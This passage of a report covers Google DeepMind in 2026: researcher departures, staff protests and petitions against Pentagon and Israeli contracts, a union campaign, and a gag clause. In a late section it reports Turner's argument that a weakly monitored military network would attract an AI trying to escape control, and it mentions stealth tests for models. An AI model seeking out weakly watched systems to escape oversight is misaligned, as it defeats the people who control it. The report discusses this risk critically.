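Silver's departure, which DeepMind confirmed in January 2026, came closest to a scientific disagreement. In April 2025 he had argued on DeepMind's own podcast that language models were limited by what humans already knew, and that AI would need to discover things for itself through reinforcement learning. He told friends he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI", according to a person familiar with his plans (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). His new London company,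 Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round, so investors were willing to fund the kind of research he wanted to do.

Jumper has given no public reason for going to Anthropic. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts that money was the main reason and thinks Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity there. Anthropic was expanding in biology and had just bought a small biotechnology company for $400 million in stock. Kahn also reports a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind than in the years just before ChatGPT. His explanation is an informed guess. Jumper had been interested in using language models such as Gemini as tools for science, so he did not obviously leave to get away from them.

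Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI the same week. He said only that he was proud of his team at Google and "excited" about the new job, according to The Star's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). His history suggests that he doesn't dislike products. He first left Google in 2021 because it was too slow to turn his chatbot into a product, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought him back.

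Jeff Dean gave the fullest explanation of the four. Besides wanting more freedom from a public company's financial interests, he seems to have missed working somewhere small. In June he told graduates at his old university that he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999", when Google had 20 employees. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* suggests he felt the same itch at 58. His company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research itself, with AI proposing experiments, running them and learning from the results thousands of times over. Google told Axios that his exit was unrelated to Hassabis's change of job on the same day. In a note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits Dean with honouring a pledge by leaving.

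Two of the four researchers left to pursue work they could apparently do better elsewhere, and a third may have left for the same reason. The fourth had spent years wanting Google to move faster.

### Money, exhaustion and falling behind

Zeki found that 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. All three companies train large models and sell products built on them. Someone who simply hated working on products would have had little reason to join any of them, so a good part of the movement must have other causes.

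Pay was the obvious reason to leave. An investor told Smith that in 2023 recruiters were already calling DeepMind researchers about salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. Meta later made much larger offers, and Google responded with retention bonuses and stock that its best researchers could collect sooner than usual. Google could not easily match the appeal of shares in a company about to go public, because Alphabet was already worth about $4 trillion and nobody expected its shares to multiply tenfold. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee told Nolan. Google said that people regularly moved between technology companies and that it focused on attracting those who shared DeepMind's mission.

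Money only partly explains why researchers moved to richer employers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists other things that top researchers weigh, including access to computing power, which company is likely to lead, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 could have had more than one of these reasons, so they may not give an honest or clear answer if asked which was decisive.

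Exhaustion affected the people on Gemini most. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time", and said constant crunch time usually doesn't work well because people burn out. Google responded that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had said publicly how excited they were. These engineers had accepted the new priority but were worn out by it, a different problem from Dai's or Silver's.

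Nolan's interviewees also linked the low morale to being behind, but the complaints conflicted. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind employees and executives were worried because Google had no clear product for businesses that wanted AI to write code. They wanted Google to be better at products. Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French company Mistral, had told Smith's publication in 2023 that DeepMind was "not innovative enough", and another founder said that a large listed company worried too much about releasing anything imperfect. Bureaucracy annoyed both groups because it slowed both product launches and papers.

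### Researchers who welcomed the change

Jayakumar understood why colleagues from academic backgrounds were unhappy that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority", but he thought the company was right. He told Smith that Google had never moved faster, and that he would have been more worried if it had kept its main effort on open-ended research. By then he had left to start his own company, so he had no job at Google to protect.

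A former senior engineer quoted in *Google*, from the newsletter 94040, was more enthusiastic. "Purpose was back," the engineer said of the months after the merger. "There was no goofing around." Some people were coordinating their work on Gemini across eight time zones, and there was little time to argue over whose name came first on a paper.

It is hard to know how many others felt this way. Some researchers may have joined Gemini because they found it the most interesting project at the laboratory, and others, as McGrath suggested, because it had the chips, but outsiders cannot tell which. Contented staff also have less reason to talk to reporters, so the interviews probably make the laboratory sound unhappier than it was. A growing share of its staff joined after 2023, when anyone applying would have known that Gemini was the main job.

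## How staff concerned with safety and military use responded

Some of the laboratory's staff took up the founders' argument about who should control its technology, mostly because of Google's military contracts. They started with a letter in 2024, and by November 2026 they were asking a British government body to order a union ballot. Some feared that a future AGI would escape human control, while others objected to what armies and police forces could do with the systems Google already sold.

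### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, asked Google in a letter dated 16 May 2024 to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME revealed the letter that August. The signatories named no country and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to a report that Google sold cloud computing and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry, under a larger contract with Israel called Project Nimbus.

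The concerned staff wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new body to keep such users out in future. They wrote that military work "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles" and that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns.

The appeal to the AI principles was weaker than it looked, because the 2018 version banned weapons but not military customers. DeepMind's founders had obtained a broader promise when they sold the company, but Google had never published it, so staff could not cite its wording.

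Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes seen by TIME, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that the terms of service legally bound Google's cloud customers. She added that she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI, and that it was why she had joined the company and stayed.

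Her first assurance covered what DeepMind itself built, but the signatories were worried about how Google's customers used it. Her second depended on Google noticing when a customer broke the terms, and several Google workers had told TIME that the company could see little of how governments used its cloud. Google said that Project Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. One signatory called this statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

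Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons eight months after Ibrahim's answer. One employee had already told TIME that military contracts were not "really our decision any more", which fairly described the laboratory's position after the merger.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

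Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote the most detailed inside account of a protest. He worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that events unrelated to AGI prompted his campaign in January 2026: officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot dead at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved.

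Turner thought a petition would fail, because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He also thought Google could tolerate a hundred engineers resigning, but not the loss of ten people it could hardly replace. He then decided he might need only one, Jeff Dean, who helped lead Gemini and had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division, but none of them replied.

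In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Turner set out to stop Google from accepting similar terms. He posted a message in the laboratory's internal channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and privately asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two, asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.

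The petition opposed mass surveillance only of Americans, although many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone. They had narrowed the demand to make success more likely. Turner later regretted this because they had made a concession before the negotiations started.

In March he helped find signatories for a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Dean signed, as did eighteen people from Google DeepMind, eight of them through him. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, then reported that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests, and these officials feared it might back out again. The brief may therefore have slowed the deal, but it did not stop it.

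Turner wrote his 25-page proposal for military contracts partly to give Dean something specific to demand from Pichai. Besides the review body, it contained two rules. The first would bar Google's AI from systems that choose and attack targets unless a human had appropriate control over each attack, which a neutral auditor would check. The second would bar customers from using it to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. The rules would still allow missile defence, logistics and the analysis of identified suspects. If a government wanted permission for all lawful uses, Google would first ask to see the legal memos explaining why the planned uses were lawful.

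Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. After Hassabis had passed the proposal to senior policy staff, people who worked for them seemed enthusiastic but told Turner an answer would take months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but got no reply.

All this time, senior managers were telling Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign a deal allowing all lawful uses. Turner replied with a memo arguing that Google probably would, because it held many government contracts, faced antitrust cases and had already weakened its principles. The managers were asking him to trust the leaders' good intentions, much as Hassabis had argued for trust over formal rules. Within two months, Turner's forecast proved more accurate than theirs.

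Turner also looked for help outside the company. At a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement. Russell agreed on stage that the association he chairs would probably poll its members about supporting Anthropic, but the poll never took place. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher, declined through his office to make a statement. Turner was surprised that nobody else at the conference raised the Pentagon's ultimatum.

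This account of other people's choices comes from one man, Turner, who concedes that readers cannot check what he writes about private conversations. His judgement of Dean is especially uncertain. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But he also believes the Pentagon would have refused binding terms from anyone, in which case Dean could have threatened to resign and still got none.

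### The letter of April 2026 and the public criticism

As the deal approached, employees wrote to Pichai. Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'* puts the number of signatures at more than 560 when they sent the letter, and later reports give more than 600. The signatories came from Google's AI and cloud divisions, many of them from DeepMind, according to eWeek. They asked Pichai to refuse all classified work because Google could not see what its AI was doing on a secret network. "We want to see AI benefit humanity," they wrote, in words close to DeepMind's description of its mission. Turner signed, though he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit to set.

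Google signed the agreement within hours. Turner writes that Google did not announce the deal to its staff, and that he learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the next day.

Several employees then criticised their employer by name. Andreas Kirsch told Business Insider that he was "incredibly ashamed" and "speechless", according to IBTimes UK. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that he called the clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin", and thought it so obviously empty that readers should feel insulted. Turner, who had not yet resigned, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal,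 and called it "Shameful", according to Fortune (2026).

Kirsch later set out his objections in an essay, *Trust Is Not Governance*. Turner thought it reached the same conclusion he had, that a trusted person inside the company cannot replace a binding structure. Kirsch was still working at the laboratory when Turner wrote this, so staff could voice objections without resigning, though doing so took some courage.

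### The union campaign

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) statement *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign for a union to widespread concern over Google's decision in 2025 to abandon its weapons pledge. On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, staff in London asked the company to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as their representatives. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, if they succeeded, theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory.

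The union announced that 98 per cent had voted in favour. Only its own members at DeepMind took part, so strong support was to be expected, and the union did not say in its statement how many had voted. A DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements are accurate, because the wider staff had not voted.

The organisers wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for employees to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar body during their talks with Google. One employee hoped the union would help the leaders "grow a spine" and stand up for the values they had preached in public. Another wanted staff to have a say in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even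 a seat on Alphabet's board.

Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered to talk through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This started a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

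John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, said management had sent its personnel staff to the meetings and treated the meetings as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides of the question and "acted in good faith from the outset". *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that at the beginning of December the organisers expected a ballot soon. It puts the number of employees covered at 1,200, while earlier reports gave about 1,000. The article openly favours the union and relies partly on two anonymous supporters, so its claim that management has been "timid" needs some caution.

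Even a large majority might not get the organisers what they want. When Google turned down the first request, its spokesperson described it as a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues that a union could negotiate only on these subjects. British law largely supports this, since an employer required to recognise a union must bargain over those three subjects but can decline to discuss others. Google could therefore recognise the unions and still refuse to discuss the Pentagon.

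Recognition would still help the organisers, because a recognised union can ballot its members, speak for a named workforce and give some protection to individuals who would otherwise have to complain alone. In May, the Communication Workers Union also spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Such a strike would threaten Google far more than a letter, but organisers do not seem close to calling one. A third union, Prospect, has gained the right to recruit in Google's British offices under a new law, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

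### Two resignations

Turner left on 9 June 2026. He had been wondering since February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, and thinks he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had refused the deal. After Google signed it, he writes, he "just couldn't do any more work". He did not join a rival, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. This makes his account more credible than those of people who received a large bonus to join a competitor.

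Turner considers DeepMind a failed experiment in responsible corporate governance. Hassabis, Legg and Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, so he thinks they should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge, said that they no longer held it, or resigned. A signatory could reasonably rely on the difference between a contract that fails to forbid such weapons and help in building them. Turner answers that Google gave up the right to know, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

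Hassabis told Mallaby that he and Suleyman had matured through the negotiations with Google, and that one had to "move from idealist to realist, but hopefully still with your values". He and Turner both appeal to the founding mission. Turner treats it as a set of promises that outsiders can check, while Hassabis treats it as an aim that a leader must be free to pursue as circumstances change. Staff can accept Hassabis's view only if they trust his judgement.

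Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026 because she objected to Google's existing contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, distinguishes her from researchers who had left AI companies because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. She had joined in 2023, when she thought of DeepMind as "a dream company", and worked on using AI to send power through the electricity grid more efficiently.

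Liguori came to see this work as a cover for the rest. In Breese (2026), *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she calls it "building the nice face of the devil". The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she called it a fantasy that AI would cut waste and "benefit humanity" in the present world, and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents was "a terrible idea". Like many people who worry about AGI, she thought the race was dangerous, but for different reasons.

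She also published her employment contract, which barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for the rest of their lives. In November, current staff argued that the clause could stop people from warning the public about dangerous AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). British law overrides any contract that prevents legally protected whistleblowing. But that protection covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing and danger, so a researcher who thought a future model might become unsafe could not be sure of qualifying.

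Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital. Researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too, since a company can later reverse a policy of not enforcing a clause. Steinhorn reports that Google is now considering this. The people worried about AGI and the people opposed to military work agreed on this point, which may be why they made more progress on it than on weapons.

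### Safety researchers who stayed

Most of the laboratory's safety researchers seem to have stayed. Turner knew of only one other person who left over the Pentagon deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, who said that "management has lost its moral compass". The safety researchers who stayed have said little in public about why. The gag clause does not fully explain their silence, because it would not have stopped them from defending the company. But an honest defence would probably have included some criticism, and a researcher with influence inside Google may prefer not to use it up on a public argument.

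There is a good case for staying, especially for someone whose main worry is AGI. A researcher at the laboratory can study its strongest models before the public sees them, while outsiders usually have to work with weaker open models or whatever access a company gives them. The researcher can also help write the rules for releasing a model. An outside critic could have proposed the stealth tests that Mary Phuong and her colleagues designed, but could not have run them on an unreleased Gemini model or put them into Google's rules.

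There is less evidence that safety staff influence the decision to release a model. The framework gives them a formal part in it, but Google has apparently never described a case in which they stopped or delayed a Gemini release. Such a case might well remain secret. The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that they cannot always get even the documentation published on time. A researcher could still have good reasons to stay that outsiders would never learn about.

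Turner rejects the argument for staying to steer the company. "What steering?" he asks, pointing to the terms of the Pentagon deal. His objection is strong against anyone who stayed to limit military use, but less convincing against someone who studies deceptive models. Pichai and the cloud division could ignore the laboratory on a government contract and still accept its advice on testing, because following that advice costs Google less and may protect its business.

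The concerns about AGI and military use overlap, however. Turner argues that an isolated military network where nobody checked Gemini's reasoning would be an attractive target for an AI trying to escape control, because it would be weakly monitored and offer access to powerful people and infrastructure. If he is right, even a researcher who cares only about AGI has a reason to object to the contract.

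Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong raised other arguments for staying. One doubted that Google would achieve much by openly opposing the Trump administration, and expected it to lose money and its most principled staff. The same reader suggested that a company might sign such a deal and then quietly fail to deliver. Someone replied that the contract's terms left little room for this and that no senior executive seemed likely to lead such resistance.

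Turner's campaign is some evidence for staying, although he does not present it that way. He could organise the petition, reach Dean and put a proposal to Hassabis only because he worked there. Pentagon officials worried about the brief because its signatories were current Google employees. His resignation brought the story to a wider public but ended his access as an employee.

### What the protests changed

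In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that, as Fortune (2025) describes it, explored using AI to help weapons identify targets. Several people resigned, and the protest led Google to end its involvement. Google also wrote its first AI principles. Eight years later the protesters could not get a single binding clause. According to Nolan, current and former employees said layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position.

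That explanation fits Google as a whole better than it fits DeepMind, which was losing researchers to richer offers and trying hard to keep them. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. AI researchers can have great bargaining power individually but little as a group, since Google can pay the most valuable people to stay. Turner had considered this when he put his hopes in Dean. He thought if several senior people threatened to leave together, a few retention bonuses of $15 million would break up the group.

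The government's pressure had also grown. Google had lost a contract by refusing Project Maven, whereas a refusal in 2026 risked the kind of punishment that Anthropic received. Refusing would not have kept AI off the Pentagon's networks, because rivals had already agreed to supply it, but it might have helped the companies resist together, as Turner hoped.

The protests brought Google into formal talks with two unions, led it to relax the lifelong ban on criticism, and may have delayed the Pentagon agreement. They did not change what a military customer can do with Gemini.

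It is hard to know how many of their colleagues agreed with the protesters. About one employee in twenty signed the 2024 letter. Turner's petition drew slightly more signatures in a day or two, but the laboratory had grown since then, so the share was probably no larger. The letter of April 2026 had three times as many signatures as the first, from a much bigger pool that included the cloud division. Some people who agreed will have kept quiet because they feared for their careers or thought a letter was pointless. Others support military work, oppose a union, or do not think about the question much. A ballot in London would be the first vote open to all of them, but it would be about forming a union, not about whether Google should work for the Pentagon.
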